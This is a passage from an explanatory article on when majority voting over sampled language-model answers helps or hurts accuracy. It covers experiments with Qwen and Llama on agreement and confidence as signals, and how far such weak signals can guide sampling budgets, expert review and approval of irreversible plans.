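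Voting lowers accuracy on a question when a wrong answer is the most common one. Suppose 30 percent of a model's samples give the right answer and 50 percent give the same wrong one. A single sample is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over 64 samples almost never is. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. In Bahuguna's data, the gains outweighed the losses, so average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. Accuracy still fell on most questions, which the average alone doesn't show.

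Bahuguna then tried to use agreement to decide how many samples each question needed. His rule took eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75 percent agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8 percent for Qwen and 31.2 percent for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64.

The rule could hardly have done better, because both of its branches return the most common answer. It can't help where the most common answer is wrong, and those are the questions that voting harms. More telling is how often the most common answer was right at different levels of agreement:

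| Agreement share | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was some evidence that Qwen's answer was right, but it was no evidence for Llama, which did barely better than guessing on these questions. So agreement could not reliably identify the questions where voting would do harm. Both models are small and don't reason at length before answering, and Bahuguna tested only this question set.

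Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen preferred the letter it gave over the next best one. Across all questions, 82 percent of right answers showed a strong preference (a margin above 10 nats), compared with 76 percent of wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, he detected no difference. The preference was typically just as strong in samples that contradicted the majority, with a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The strength of the preference therefore helps a little in finding hard questions but doesn't help in choosing between conflicting answers. These results led him to withdraw an earlier claim that confidence does not indicate correctness at all.

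An AUROC computed over all questions together mixes the ability to rank samples within a question with the ability to rank questions against each other. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that only the ability to rank samples within a question predicts whether weighting votes by confidence will beat a plain majority. Choosing among ten sampled plans for one task also requires that ability. Deciding which tasks to send to an expert requires a ranking across tasks.

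### Which uses can tolerate a weak signal

Using disagreement to decide how many samples to draw is low-risk, because a mistake mostly wastes computation. Compared with always voting over 64 samples, Bahuguna's rule used 63 percent of the samples for Qwen and 71 percent for Llama, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ding's simulation of early stopping gave a similar result.

Even a weak signal can help decide which tasks people review first. In the example of 1,000 tasks, experts who review the 260 flagged tasks find 140 gaps, while 260 tasks picked at random would contain about 52. With the weaker signal, they find 70 gaps in 190 reviews instead of about 38. Experts should still check some tasks on which the samples agree. A random 50 of the 810 tasks that the weaker signal leaves unflagged would contain about eight gaps, enough to show that the model can have gaps even where its samples agree.

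Approving an irreversible plan because the samples agree is much riskier. Suppose every plan for a task with a gap fails, and an expert's check would catch the failure. If 8 percent of unflagged tasks have a hidden gap, skipping the check saves money only if a failure costs less than about 12 times as much as the check. At 16 percent, the limit is about six times. A wasted bowl of soup may cost less than that, but a plan that could start a kitchen fire needs a check by a validator or a person, however well the samples agree, because a fire would cost more than the limit.
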